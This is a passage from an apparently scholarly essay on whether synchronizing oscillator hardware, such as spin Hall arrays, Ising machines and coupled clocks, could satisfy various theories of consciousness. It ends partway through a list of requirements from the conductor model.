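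Intuition is a poor guide to whether a mismatch in frequency or timescale matters. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and Searle concludes that running a program does not produce understanding. The room would be extremely slow, but Searle holds that this makes no difference. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, compare it to a dark room where a man waves a magnet to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The frequency of the waves he makes is too low to be visible, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so he sees nothing and wrongly concludes that the theory is false.

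The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but they argue that its apparent lack of understanding proves nothing. Their comparison with light also shows how frequency can matter without being essential. Slow electromagnetic waves and visible light are the same kind of thing, but an eye responds only to a narrow band of frequencies because of the molecules it contains. Similarly, a rhythm's frequency might matter in a brain because the rest of the brain is tuned to it.

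### What a frequency condition could mean

Taken literally, a theory that specifies 40 hertz requires that frequency whatever else the system is like. If every process in a person's brain were slowed tenfold, along with everything that reaches the senses, the gamma rhythm would drop to 4 hertz. The person would still report the same experiences in the same order, ten times more slowly, but on the literal reading might no longer have any. This loss would be odd, though not contradictory, because there would be no sign of it in the person's behaviour or memory.

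Crick and Koch's 1990 theory comes closest to requiring a specific frequency band, but even they describe its 40 to 70 hertz range only as probable. Experiments on brains could hardly establish such a requirement. When a drug or an electrical device changes one rhythm, the cells and connections around it keep their usual pace, so any effect on consciousness could come from the mismatch. The requirement would also be among the easiest for hardware to meet, since a larger capacitor is enough to slow an oscillator into the band.

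A second possibility is that the ratio between rhythms matters. Hunt and Schooler's theory of consciousness incorporates Fries's pairing of a slow theta rhythm with a faster gamma rhythm. Hunt (2026) adds in *The goo that binds us* that coupling between fast and slow rhythms increases during tasks that need conscious processing and is minimal in unconscious states.

Young, Hunt and Ericson (2022), in *The Slowest Shared Resonance*, suggest that each of the brain's main frequency bands tends to be centred at twice the frequency of the one below. They cite an experiment in which a 2:1 ratio between alpha and theta frequencies became more common during mental effort and less common when people tried to empty their minds. The bands they list fit the doubling pattern only partly. The middle of alpha is 1.8 times the middle of theta, and beta is about twice alpha, but theta is 3.4 times delta and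 gamma is 3.3 times beta.

Speeding up all of a network's rhythms by the same factor preserves the ratios between their frequencies. A network with a 100-megahertz rhythm would therefore need a slower one at about 10 megahertz to imitate a 40-hertz rhythm nested in a 4-hertz one. The spin Hall array does not meet this condition at any speed, because all its oscillators share one frequency and no slower rhythm groups their cycles.

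The remaining possibility is that a rhythm has to match the timing of the events it binds. Hunt and Schooler cite Semir Zeki's finding that people perceive colour and motion at slightly different times, so a process that joins them has to allow for the gap. Young and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with a slower alpha rhythm were more likely to see a pair of flashes as one. The researchers concluded that two flashes merge when they fall within the same cycle, which lasts 125 milliseconds at 8 hertz and 83 at 12. However, the experiment compared different people, so some other difference between them might affect both the rhythm and the perception.

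This reading fits the binding theories of Crick, Koch and Singer best, because in those theories synchrony serves a function that has a natural timescale. It also fits Fries's account, in which signalling depends on when spikes arrive. A 100-megahertz network could bind signals that arrive nanoseconds apart, such as pulses from other circuits. To bind two flashes 50 milliseconds apart, it would need a slower rhythm or a memory that lasts 5 million cycles. McFadden's and Pockett's field theories set no frequency condition of any of these kinds.

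### How far one cycle reaches

Hunt also uses frequency to limit the size of a conscious unit. As a formula, his rule is

x = v/f

where v is the speed of the signals that link the parts, f is the frequency they share and x is the size of the unit. Closer To Truth's *Hunt and Schooler’s General Resonance Theory*, an entry that Hunt checked, specifies that f is the slowest shared frequency. For Hunt and Schooler's theta waves, at 3 metres per second and 5 hertz, x is 60 centimetres.

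The ratio v/f is the wavelength, and the equations of synchronization give that distance no special role. In the two-oscillator model, delays between a quarter and three-quarters of a wavelength work against in-phase locking, and delays just beyond three-quarters favour it again. *Calculating the Boundaries of Consciousness in General Resonance Theory* (2020), where Hunt set out the formula, presents it as a heuristic, which seems right.

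One value in Hunt and Schooler's table also looks wrong. They give a distance of 4.9 millimetres for vibrations at 613 terahertz in tubulin, a protein inside neurons. That would require signals ten thousand times faster than light. At the speed of light, the distance is about half a micrometre.

A bigger problem is choosing v. Hunt (2026) argues that electromagnetic fields cross brain tissue at about 50 kilometres per second. At 40 hertz, this makes x about 1,250 metres, which is long enough to include everyone in a concert hall. The formula can therefore give only an upper limit, and the theory has to rely on its other requirement, that the parts influence one another strongly enough to lock.

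Young and colleagues looked for support in the body, predicting that organs farther from the brain would share slower rhythms with it. They found shared rhythms of 0.05 hertz for the stomach, 0.1 hertz for the heart and 3 to 4 hertz for the eyes. These frequencies follow the predicted order, but they come from few organs, and each organ's rhythm has its own explanation. The stomach's 20-second rhythm, for example, drives the contractions that move food along.

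For electrical signals in a chip, x, the distance a signal travels in one cycle, is 2 metres at 100 megahertz and 7.6 millimetres at 26.2 gigahertz. The spin Hall array that ran at 26.2 gigahertz is only about 26 micrometres long, so it would fit inside one unit. But Behera and colleagues explain the array's behaviour by spin waves that the oscillators exchange, and spin waves are much slower. They would have to travel at about 680 kilometres per second for x to span the array. At 2 kilometres per second, a more typical speed, x is 76 nanometres, less than twice the spacing between neighbouring oscillators, which would make the array far too large to be one unit. Whether the array could be one unit therefore depends on which signal counts.

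The formula also favours slow hardware. A vanadium dioxide network at 2 kilohertz would have a limit of 100 kilometres.

### The timescale with the most causal power

Integrated information theory does not set a frequency in advance. The only timescale that counts is the one at which a system's parts have the greatest effect on one another as a whole. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* treats steps of minutes, milliseconds and microseconds as candidates.

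Giulio Tononi gave the reasoning for brains in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004). He imagined stimulating one half of a brain in many different ways and watching the other half. After a tenth of a millisecond, no signal has had time to cross, so integrated information is zero. After 100 milliseconds, different stimuli have produced different effects. Waiting much longer adds nothing, because the signal delays have passed and the synaptic currents have ended. Tononi therefore expected integrated information to peak between tens and hundreds of milliseconds, which is roughly the timescale of experience.

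The shortest timescale leaves nothing out, but it does not always make a system most integrated. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) showed this with small model systems in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*. They grouped several parts, over several steps, into one larger element and considered only its inputs and outputs. These larger elements can share more inputs and outputs than the small ones do, which makes the system more integrated. *Intrinsic units* (2026) shows that this gain requires at least two parts, because with a single part, lengthening the step only adds up the randomness of the shorter steps.

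Measurements partly support Tononi's reasoning. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* (2022) reports that in simulations, integrated information peaked at the timescale on which the elements interact, as his reasoning suggests. But in real recordings it peaked at about 5 milliseconds, a shorter timescale than he had predicted for consciousness.

In hardware, the timescale at which integrated information peaks should shorten as the device gets faster. Small vanadium dioxide networks settle within about 25 cycles, so if a similar network ran at 100 megahertz, its parts would exert most of their influence on one another within 250 nanoseconds. Speed alone would not lower its integrated information, as long as the delays and noise changed in proportion. But any experience the theory assigned to it would come in moments far shorter than human ones,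 and since only one timescale counts, the same network could not also have an experience at a human pace.

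## Whether continuous phase matters

The phase of a real oscillator varies smoothly and can take any value from 0 to 360 degrees, whereas a phase stored in eight bits jumps between 256 values. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that consciousness needs analogue processes, so oscillator hardware could have an advantage over a digital simulation even if both ran at the right speed. Whether it does depends largely on what "analogue" means, because an oscillator can be analogue in one sense and not in another.

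### Three meanings of "analogue"

A system can have continuous states, so that there is always another state between any two. It can change continuously in time instead of in steps. Or it can represent one quantity by the size of another, as a mercury thermometer represents temperature by the height of its column.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined analogue systems by their continuous states. In an analogue system, there is always a possible mark between any two different marks, while in a digital system every mark is clearly separate from the rest. David Lewis (1971), in *Analog and Digital*, objected with the example of a computer that represents 137 by a resistance of 137 ohms. If a switch sets the resistance by connecting 137 one-ohm resistors, no setting lies between 137 and 138, yet engineers would still call the computer analogue.

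Lewis therefore defined analogue representation as the use of a simple physical quantity, which may be rounded off. Digital representation combines several parts that each have only a few values, like the ten-position wheels of a car's odometer. In *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* (2018), Corey Maley agrees that continuous variables are common in analogue computation but not essential to it.

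| System | Continuous states? | Continuous time? | What the phase represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free oscillator | Yes | Yes | A quantity, such as a shade of grey, if the designer uses it that way |
| Oscillator under second-harmonic injection | Yes, but only two are stable | Yes | One of two labels |
| Parametron in a computer | Yes, but only two are stable | In the circuit, but the computation goes in steps | A binary digit |
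| Clocked digital oscillator | No | No | A rounded quantity |

In max-cut, the phases 0 and 180 degrees only label the two groups. A phase of 180 degrees does not represent more of anything than a phase of 0, so the representation is not analogue, even though the oscillator has continuous states and runs in continuous time. Parametrons are digital in Lewis's sense when a row of them holds the digits of a number.

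Haverkort and Todri-Sanial's clocked network stores its phases as digital numbers, but each oscillator's wave lags in proportion to its number. A lag that varies in even steps is much like Lewis's row of resistors, so the output could count as analogue even though neither the network's states nor its time is continuous.

### The argument from continuity

The case for continuity can be put in four steps:

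1. Consciousness depends on brain processes that vary continuously, and it needs the continuity itself, not just what the processes achieve.
2. A digital calculation moves in steps between separate states.
3. A digital calculation therefore lacks something that consciousness needs, however closely it follows a brain.
4. Coupled oscillators vary continuously, so they could have what the calculation lacks.

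Step 2 is true of the calculation but not of the machine. The voltages in a processor pass through every value between low and high, but engineers design the circuits so that the values in between don't affect the result. A supporter of the argument can therefore say, as with a processor's clock signal, that the continuity is real but isn't part of the calculation.

Step 1 is more doubtful. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections of this kind by level and force. The level is whether an objection concerns what a system computes, how it computes it or how it is physically built. The weakest objections challenge only the idea that computation determines consciousness, stronger ones imply that digital consciousness is unlikely, and the strongest imply that it is impossible.

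The claim that consciousness needs analogue processing is about how a system computes. Campero and colleagues put it in the strongest class, but add that it belongs there only if being analogue matters in itself. If the brain uses analogue processes only to carry out some function, a digital system might carry out the same function, perhaps by approximating those processes. They also note that even the strong version would not rule out consciousness in neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the physical workings of the brain.

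Campero and colleagues treat time as a separate and weaker objection. The usual definition of a computation leaves out how long each step takes, so a program could pause for a thousand years in the middle of an experience, and it is unclear whether the experience would last that long or stop. They think the definition could simply be extended to include timing. A digital computer that kept to a schedule could then qualify, although it would still work in steps.

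### Spikes and continuous fields

An obvious objection to step 1 is that neurons also work in discrete events, since they either fire a spike or do not. Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, reply that brains combine the discrete and the continuous so closely that neither can be removed. Voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly and determine when a neuron fires, and each spike then changes them.

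Milinkovic gives several examples of continuous processes in the brain. Some neurons never fire spikes and instead pass on a graded voltage, and work from the 1990s showed that such signals can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs respond to the order in which signals arrive. Electric fields also make nearby neurons more or less likely to fire without any signal crossing a synapse. Milinkovic thinks a digital system can only approximate the continuity that a brain has.

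This mixture is one of three features that Milinkovic and Aru think consciousness may require. Another is that processes at different scales, from single molecules to the whole brain, depend on one another too closely to be separated into software and hardware. The third is that a limited energy supply shapes the brain's structure and activity. In their summary for the Neuroscience News article *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, they write that in such a system "the algorithm is the substrate". They do not claim that the three features are sufficient for consciousness.

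A mixture of discrete and continuous processes is not sufficient for consciousness, because a pendulum clock has that mixture in its sudden pushes and smooth swing. A vanadium dioxide oscillator has it too.

Milinkovic and his colleagues measured how strongly small-scale and large-scale brain activity depend on each other, and found that the dependence tends to be stronger in waking than in sleep or under anaesthesia. But it was also low in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, and ketamine did not simply reduce it. The measure is calculated from the statistics of brain activity, so an accurate digital simulation should get the same score as the brain it copies. The results therefore give little support to the claim that continuity matters in itself.

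### How many phases noise leaves

Noise is another reason to doubt step 1. If an oscillator's phase wanders at random, nothing that reads the phase can use its exact value.

Suppose the jitter, the typical random error in the phase, is 1 per cent of a cycle, or 3.6 degrees. An engineer who wants to tell phases apart reliably might space them six standard deviations apart, which is 21.6 degrees. A reading then goes wrong only if the error exceeds three standard deviations, about once in 370 readings if the errors follow a bell curve. The number of phases that fit in a cycle is

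M = 1/(6j)

where j is the jitter as a fraction of a cycle. With j = 0.01, M is 16.7, so 16 phases fit, and the oscillator can hold 4 bits. Halving the jitter adds only one more bit. To hold even two phases, the jitter has to be below about 8 per cent of a cycle.

Very steady oscillators have more distinguishable phases, but not enormously more. If the linewidth of Behera and colleagues' 26.2-gigahertz array comes from purely random drift, its phase drifts by about 0.04 per cent of a cycle during each cycle. About 425 phases can then be told apart, which amounts to fewer than 9 bits. After 100 cycles the drift is ten times as large, and only about 42 phases can be told apart.

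The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) applies this reasoning to Milinkovic and Aru's argument. Converting sound to digital music loses something, but an analogue system also varies from one run to the next. The loss need not matter if the rounding error is smaller than this variation.

By that standard, 4 bits are not quite enough for an oscillator with 1 per cent jitter. Four bits give 16 phases, spaced 6.25 per cent of a cycle apart, and rounding to the nearest one causes a typical error of 1.8 per cent (the spacing divided by the square root of 12). With 5 bits the error falls to 0.9 per cent, just below the jitter, and with 8 bits it is 0.11 per cent.

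### How good an approximation has to be

Small rounding errors can still do harm if they happen at every step of a calculation. For example, the two clocks whose frequency difference and coupling were both 1 locked 30 degrees apart. A program that starts them in phase and uses time steps of a hundredth of a second should increase the phase difference by 0.57 degrees in the first step. With 8 bits, the possible values are 1.4 degrees apart, so the program rounds the increase down to zero. The same happens at every later step, so the simulated clocks stay in phase.

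With 16 bits, the phase difference grows to about 29.8 degrees before rounding stops it. More bits can bring it as close to 30 degrees as required. A computer can also simulate larger networks that follow the phase equation. Because the sine changes smoothly, shorter steps and more digits can make the phase error as small as required over any fixed period.

Near an unstable balance, such as the clocks' other resting point at 150 degrees, a tiny error can determine the outcome. But noise determines the outcome for real clocks too, so a fair test is whether the program produces each outcome as often as the clocks do.

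Campero and colleagues mention a possible exception to this reply. Some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can calculate, although an analogue device might in principle produce them. The phase equation is not one of these, and nobody has shown that the brain relies on any. *Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* adds that noise reduces analogue networks to the computing power of ordinary digital machines. The networks' extra power would depend on exact values that noise destroys.

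In a dissertation at the University of Munich, Stukelj rejects on empirical grounds the premise that brains compute with continuous signals. He also argues that the premise fits badly with how neuroscientists use the ideas of noise and miscomputation, presumably because no fluctuation could count as an error if every exact value of a signal were part of the computation.

### What a defender of continuity can answer

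Noise limits how many phases anyone can tell apart, but it does not reduce the number of phases an oscillator can have. With a jitter of 3.6 degrees, a single reading cannot reliably separate 0 degrees from 3, or 3 from 6. If phases that cannot be told apart were the same phase, sixty such steps would make 0 and 180 degrees the same, yet those two are easy to tell apart. The 16 phases in the calculation are separate only because the engineer chose to avoid the values between them, and a free oscillator passes through all of those values.

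Averaging repeated readings can also reveal finer differences in phase. If the errors in 100 readings are independent, a jitter of 1 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent, and 166 phases become distinguishable. This does not work if the phase itself drifts between readings.

A defender can also answer the approximation reply by saying that if consciousness needs unbroken change, a calculation with very small steps does not provide it. This answer is consistent, but a requirement that strict could exclude brains, because the electric charge across a cell membrane is carried by whole numbers of ions. Lewis makes a similar remark about liquids, which seem continuous but consist of molecules.

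Kanai and Ma show that the disagreement depends on whether a small change in a system's causal organization can greatly change its experience. If it cannot, an accurate enough digital copy of a conscious system would have nearly the same experience as the original, provided that experience depends on this organization at all. The opposing view has to hold that tiny physical differences can greatly change experience, and Kanai and Ma accept that the comparison would then have to include those differences.

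But denying it implies that a person's experience might change abruptly from moment to moment without the person being able to notice or report it, because noise constantly causes tiny differences in every brain. That is possible, but no report could ever count as evidence for it. Nor could a report support the milder claim that two states with the same effects may still feel different. Continuity may matter in itself, but the evidence from brains so far gives no good reason to think so.

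### Magnitudes and panpsychism

An argument about representation avoids the problem of noise. In *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, Arvan and Maley (2022) argue that if panpsychism is true, digital machines may be unable to have coherent experiences. They mean the version of panpsychism in which people's experiences are built from tiny experiences that belong to fundamental physical properties, such as mass and charge.

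Their argument begins with the observation that as a sound gets louder, certain neurons in the inner ear fire faster and the person hears a louder sound. If experience is made of tiny experiences tied to physical magnitudes, the brain must combine those magnitudes in a way that keeps the stimulus, the neural firing and the experience matched. Otherwise someone looking at an orange might see it flicker between purple, square and transparent.

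A digital computer does not keep the match. Suppose it uses ten voltages for the ten digits and represents 828 as 8, 2 and 8 volts. The first 8-volt signal represents 800 and the last represents 8, so the same voltage represents very different amounts. The designer could also have assigned the voltages to the digits in any order. Arvan and Maley conclude that any experiences tied to these voltages would be a jumble, like static on an old television, even if the machine behaved exactly like a person.

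Arvan and Maley's condition for analogue representation does not require continuity. They point out that a fuel gauge made of separate bars is still analogue, because fewer bars light up as the fuel runs down. A phase with only 16 values could therefore meet their condition if it rose and fell with the quantity it represented. It could do so only over part of the cycle, because phase wraps around from 359 degrees to 0.

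The argument has a gap where it moves from neurons to fundamental physics. A firing rate is not a fundamental magnitude like charge, and Arvan and Maley admit that nobody knows how the brain would combine such magnitudes. Until someone explains this, it is hard to say why a firing rate would preserve the match but a row of digits would not. They also accept that functionalists have no clear reason to agree with them. The preprint *Non-analogical panpsychism* disputes their conclusion even for panpsychists, arguing that AI may be conscious if panpsychism is true.

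Arvan and Maley's condition also differs from that of Hunt and Schooler, who are panpsychists too. Hunt and Schooler require a shared rhythm, which a network of coupled oscillators has no matter what its phases represent. Under Arvan and Maley's theory, a shared rhythm is not enough if the phases are only labels.

### Continuity in an Ising machine

An oscillator Ising machine relies on intermediate phases while it searches. For example, the three oscillators that repel one another can reach a best answer by passing through phases 120 degrees apart. This route would not exist if each oscillator could only be at 0 or 180 degrees.

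The most developed oscillator hardware uses continuous phase to reach an answer, but the answer itself has only two phases.

Even the search may not need a truly continuous phase. Haverkort and Todri-Sanial's network has only 16 phases per oscillator and Gonul and Taskin's emulator chip has 256, yet both performed well in their tests. Intermediate phases may be useful even if their number is finite.

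If consciousness needs only continuous physical change, an Ising machine with real oscillators meets that condition throughout the run, because noise keeps moving the phases slightly even after they settle. It never meets Arvan and Maley's condition, because a phase of 60 degrees during a max-cut run does not mean that a node belongs one-third to the other group. An associative memory for greyscale images comes closer, because its final phases represent shades of grey, but Allibhoy and Pasqualetti have shown this only in simulation.

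## Testing the theories on existing devices

Synchrony theories suggest six conditions that an engineer can check on a device: real oscillation, mutual coupling, changing groups, frequency, effect and extent. The table below applies them to two pendulum clocks on a beam, the 105,000-oscillator spin Hall array, Romera and colleagues' three-oscillator sequence detector, an associative memory and the COBI chip.

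*Hardware Implementation of Ring Oscillator Networks Coupled by BEOL Integrated ReRAM* (2025) describes a memory built on a circuit board, with four ring oscillators coupled through resistive memory cells that the builders programmed beforehand. The board reads each pixel from an oscillator's phase relative to a reference oscillator, and it retrieved horizontal, vertical and diagonal patterns.

| Condition | Two clocks | Spin Hall array | Sequence detector | Associative memory | COBI |
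|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real oscillation | Met: pendulums swing | Met: magnetization circles | Met: magnetization circles | Met: voltages rise and fall | Met: voltages rise and fall |
| Mutual coupling | Met: stopping one clock affects the other | Met: one sharp signal with no outside rhythm | Met: they lock through their own currents | Probably met: a resistive link normally affects both ends | Undetermined: an injected signal may hold the rhythm |
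| Changing groups | Not met: one group, no input | Not met: one group, no input | Met in a minimal form: all three lock for some inputs only | Undetermined: the builders set the couplings to suit the pattern | Not met: a new problem needs new couplings |
| Frequency (40–70 Hz) | Not met: 0.7 Hz | Not met: gigahertz | Not met: hundreds of megahertz | Probably not met: ring oscillators usually run much faster | Not met: about 5 MHz |
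| Effect | Met, but only on the clocks' own timing | Probably met: it changes how the array responds to current | Met: output power rises | Met: phases pull one another towards a pattern | Met: phases pull one another towards an answer |
| Extent | Met: both clocks | Met: the whole array | Met, among three oscillators | Met, among four oscillators | Met: the whole chip |

The array gets almost the same verdicts as the clocks. It has 105,000 oscillators, but it meets no condition that two clocks miss.

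The effect condition is very easy to meet. Shifting the phase of one clock makes both clocks run slightly fast or slow until they lock again, so any mutually coupled pair meets it. The effect is larger on ring-oscillator Ising chips because, as Wang and colleagues point out, small changes in timing can lead to a different answer. But Crick and Koch's 1990 theory also requires synchronized neurons to activate a separate process, short-term memory. In the sequence detector, a spectrum analyser outside the network measures the output, and nothing in the network responds to the result. Romera and colleagues note that their oscillators also produce an extra steady voltage when they synchronize, which simple circuits could detect. A chip that used this voltage to start another process would meet the condition more convincingly.

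COBI fails the test for changing groups because the test holds the couplings fixed, and in an Ising machine the couplings are the input. The sequence detector does better because a new sequence changes only the timing of the currents. Its three oscillators lock briefly for some sequences, then unlock. However, the experimenters had to retrain the detector for each category.

The verdict on COBI is undetermined, but switching off its second-harmonic signal would settle it. The failures on frequency matter least, because most theories do not require a particular frequency band and designers can slow most of these circuits down.

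### The problem of the pendulum clocks

Someone might think that a device is conscious simply because its parts synchronize as neurons do. The clocks provide a short argument against this:

1. If physical synchrony is sufficient for consciousness, everything that physically synchronizes is conscious.
2. Two clocks on a beam physically synchronize.
3. Two clocks on a beam are not conscious.
4. Physical synchrony is therefore not sufficient for consciousness.

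This is an over-inclusion argument, because it shows that a theory counts too many things as conscious. Nobody can prove step 3, but researchers often use simple machines for this kind of check. Chandaria and colleagues, for example, tested their method for estimating the probability of consciousness on both a human and a thermostat.

Supporters of a synchrony theory can reply that synchrony is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. This answers the objection about clocks, but it also makes synchrony in a device very weak evidence of consciousness. The spin Hall array would have met one requirement out of an unknown number. Supporters would have to specify the others before anyone could say how close a device is to meeting them all.

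They can also reply that synchrony has to play the right role, such as grouping the features of an object so that the rest of the system treats them as one thing. Synchrony has no such role in the clocks or the array, but it does on a tiny scale in the sequence detector, whose oscillators combine three events into one signal. Supporters would then have to accept that three magnets might have some experience, or add another requirement that rules them out. This is probably the most plausible reply, but functionalists can object that a digital mechanism could play the same role.

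Resonance theorists such as Hunt and Schooler can instead reject step 3 and accept that simple resonating systems have minimal experience. This position is consistent, but it depends on panpsychism, and nothing the clocks do could be evidence for or against it. It also offers little practical guidance, because finding experience almost everywhere does not settle which parts of a computer the experiences belong to. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, point out that the right way to treat a computer would depend on whether its experiences belonged to single logic gates, to programs or to the whole processor.

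### Why total synchrony is a poor candidate

A system in which everything does the same thing is unlikely to support rich experience, because a brain needs many distinguishable states to support many different experiences. If each of N oscillators can have one of two opposite phases, there are 2^(N−1) distinguishable patterns, counting a pattern and its negative as one, so ten oscillators have 512. If all the oscillators must be in phase, there is only one pattern, however many oscillators there are.

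Complete independence is no better, because then nothing joins the parts into a whole. Integrated information is an attempt to measure the combination of variety and connection. In a version that researchers can calculate from recordings, the basic quantity for a system split into two parts is

φ = I(whole) − I(part 1) − I(part 2)

Each I is the number of bits that an earlier state provides about a later one. The formula therefore measures how much better the whole predicts its own future than the two parts do separately. Suppose each part is either 0 or 1:

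| Behaviour | Whole | Two parts | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts are always 1 | 0 bits | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Each part keeps its own random starting value | 2 bits | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| Both parts keep one shared random value | 1 bit | 1 + 1 | −1 |
| The parts start at random and swap values at every step | 2 bits | 0 + 0 | 2 |

Only the swapping system scores above zero, because its parts vary and predicting either one requires knowing the other. The negative score arises because both parts carry the same bit and the formula subtracts it twice. For larger systems, researchers try every way of dividing the system in two and use the division that loses the least information, with a correction for uneven splits.

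### Integrated information in coupled oscillators

Mediano, Farah and Shanahan (2016), in *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators*, applied this measure to 256 simulated oscillators in eight groups of 32. Every oscillator had the same natural frequency. Each was coupled to all the others in its group with strength 0.6 and to some oscillators in other groups with strength 0.4. The coupling included a phase lag, α:

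dθᵢ/dt = ω + (1/64) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − α)

Like a signal delay, the lag weakens the pull into phase, and at 90 degrees the pull vanishes. The researchers ran 1,500 simulations with different lags, each lasting five million time steps. At every step they calculated the order parameter r for each group and recorded a 1 if it was above 0.8 and a 0 otherwise. They then calculated integrated information from these eight binary values.

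Integrated information was highest at a lag of about 81 degrees (0.15 radians short of 90 degrees), where only about 15 per cent of the usual pull into phase remains. At that lag, the groups kept moving in and out of synchrony without settling, a behaviour known as metastability. Integrated information fell when the network became either fully synchronized or fully disordered.

Metastability alone did not produce high integrated information, which occurred over a narrower range of lags. When Mediano and colleagues shuffled the recorded states into a random order, the measure of metastability stayed the same but integrated information fell to zero. Integrated information therefore depends on how one state leads to the next. Flipping 5 per cent of the recorded values removed about 70 per cent of it, so measuring it on real oscillators would require very accurate readings.

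By this calculation, the steadily locked clocks and the spin Hall array would score zero, because every group would be recorded as synchronized all the time. An Ising machine would also score zero once it had settled on an answer. To score highly, a device would need several groups of oscillators, with coupling just too weak to hold them in one pattern. Engineers usually try to avoid such unsettled behavior, because a network has to settle to give a final answer.

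The result supports the argument against total synchrony, but it does not favour physical oscillators over simulated ones. The oscillators in the study were simulated, and the measure uses only a record of their states, so a physical network with the same record would get the same score. Findlay and colleagues could tell the two apart because they examined the causes inside the computer.

A high score is not good evidence of consciousness either. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues repeated the oscillator study in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (2021), using a revised measure that adds back the shared information, and found a similar peak. They also found high values in some cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to simple rules. They treat integrated information as a general measure of complexity and explicitly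 separate it from claims about consciousness.

### What field theories would look for

McFadden's and Pockett's theories concern the electromagnetic field, so an engineer testing them would have to examine the field as well as the oscillators. Magnetic fields, spin waves and exchange all help couple the oscillators in the spin Hall array. Behera and colleagues found that frequency rose with current up to about five times as steeply in the largest arrays as in the smallest, which shows that the array's collective activity affects the individual oscillators. They attribute this to synchronized spin waves from neighbouring oscillators, which partly make up for the energy that the inner oscillators lose. Because this explanation relies on spin waves, the result does not show how much the magnetic field contributes.

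The sequence detector's microwave signals are electromagnetic waves, but wires guide them from one device to the next, so they are less like a field that joins the whole system. COBI's changing voltages also produce fields, but its couplers are built to carry the influence between oscillators. Someone would have to measure whether the fields add to that influence.

Percy and colleagues' framework sets out seven questions that a theory should answer before anyone uses it to judge or design an artificial system:

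1. What is the minimum condition for the simplest experience?
2. What makes experiences more complex?
3. What separates one experience, or one experiencer, from another?
4. How does information cross that boundary?
5. What determines the content of an experience, including whether it is pleasant or painful?
6. What can the conscious system do?
7. What kinds of moral actor are possible or likely?

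Percy and colleagues rated 21 field theories from 0 to 5 on how detailed their answer to each question is. The highest rating was a 4, for Pockett's account of how information becomes conscious. No theory scored above 1 on the last question. The ratings measure detail rather than plausibility, but they suggest that no field theory is yet detailed enough to fully assess a chip for consciousness.

The framework does lead to a more sensible test for McFadden's theory. In brains, he looks for fields of about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre, because fields that strong can influence neurons. Percy and colleagues argue that this number has no special meaning for a machine. An engineer should instead measure or simulate the field and check whether it changes the behaviour of at least one working part. The field also has to encode complex information, although the theory includes no way to measure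 this. McFadden treats the strong, regular fields of some epileptic seizures as too simple for consciousness. The array's single rhythm would probably fail the test for the same reason.

To test a device against Operational Architectonics, another field theory, Percy and colleagues suggest looking for waves short enough to form complex patterns inside it. At COBI's 5 megahertz, an electromagnetic wave in a wire is about 40 metres long, while the chip measures 2.4 by 2 millimetres, according to the University of Minnesota. COBI would fail by a wide margin, but so would a brain, whose gamma-band fields have a wavelength of hundreds of metres or more by Hunt's figures. Complex fields can also come from many small sources in different places, so wavelength alone is a poor test.

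Percy and colleagues nevertheless list optical oscillator networks among the systems to watch under McFadden's theory, and brain simulations that use oscillator networks among those to watch under Operational Architectonics. The three theories they examine in detail all rule out complex consciousness in ordinary digital computers, whose designers suppress stray fields.

### Godfrey-Smith's requirements

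Godfrey-Smith thinks a suitable artificial system would need "a different kind of hardware from anything around (as far as I know)". The qualification matters, because he does not discuss oscillator chips. His description contains four requirements, and existing devices meet some of them:

- **Rhythms in the machine itself.** All five systems in the table meet this requirement, because something in each of them physically oscillates.
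- **Rhythms that depend on the sizes and shapes of the parts.** The array meets this one well. At higher currents, the loss of spin waves at its short edges concentrates the activity towards the centre. A pendulum clock meets the requirement too, since the length of the pendulum sets its rate.
- **Rhythms that interact with a network of firing cells.** None of the five clearly meets this. In these devices, unlike in a brain, the oscillation that forms the rhythm is also the signal that passes between the parts.
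- **Something like cell membranes at the nodes.** None of the five has an obvious equivalent. A cell membrane keeps charges apart and lets ions through in a controlled way. A vanadium dioxide circuit does something loosely similar, because its capacitor stores charge until the device reaches a threshold and releases it. Some resistive memory cells also move charged atoms, but they do so when an engineer programs them, and the rhythm itself does not consist of that movement.

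Godfrey-Smith does not explain which property of a membrane matters. The vanadium dioxide oscillator is a reasonable start if storing charge and releasing it at a threshold is enough, but not if ions have to move back and forth as part of the rhythm. Existing hardware is therefore closer to his description than he suggests, but it does not meet two of his requirements, and those are the two that would exclude a pair of clocks.

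### A more permissive view

Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, are less worried about materials. They accept that conventional computers may have the wrong architecture for consciousness, but argue that neuromorphic hardware removes most objections in principle, because engineers can make it analogue, parallel and increasingly similar to neurons. They list spintronic memories and threshold switches among the possible components.

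Benitez and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about a baby whose cortex is degenerating. Doctors implant a soft neuromorphic chip that learns alongside the child, helps with movement and speech, and adjusts its energy supply to the child's blood sugar. Engineers later combine what many such chips have learned into a complete artificial brain and put it in a robot. Benitez and colleagues argue that if every piece of this brain can help produce a patient's conscious experience, the complete brain could be conscious.

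The argument answers the objection that a chip could never replace even one neuron, but its starting point is disputable. A chip might restore a child's speech while the remaining living tissue produced all the experience. In that case, a brain made only of chips could behave normally and feel nothing. The children's reports would not settle this, because a chip that controls speech also affects what they report.

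Benitez and colleagues are stricter about organization. They require three things of a conscious agent that can sense and act on the world:

1. It represents both an outer and an inner world, and can act on both representations.
2. It has a mechanism, the "conductor", that tells it which of the two it is acting on. This is how it can distinguish something it sees from something it imagines.
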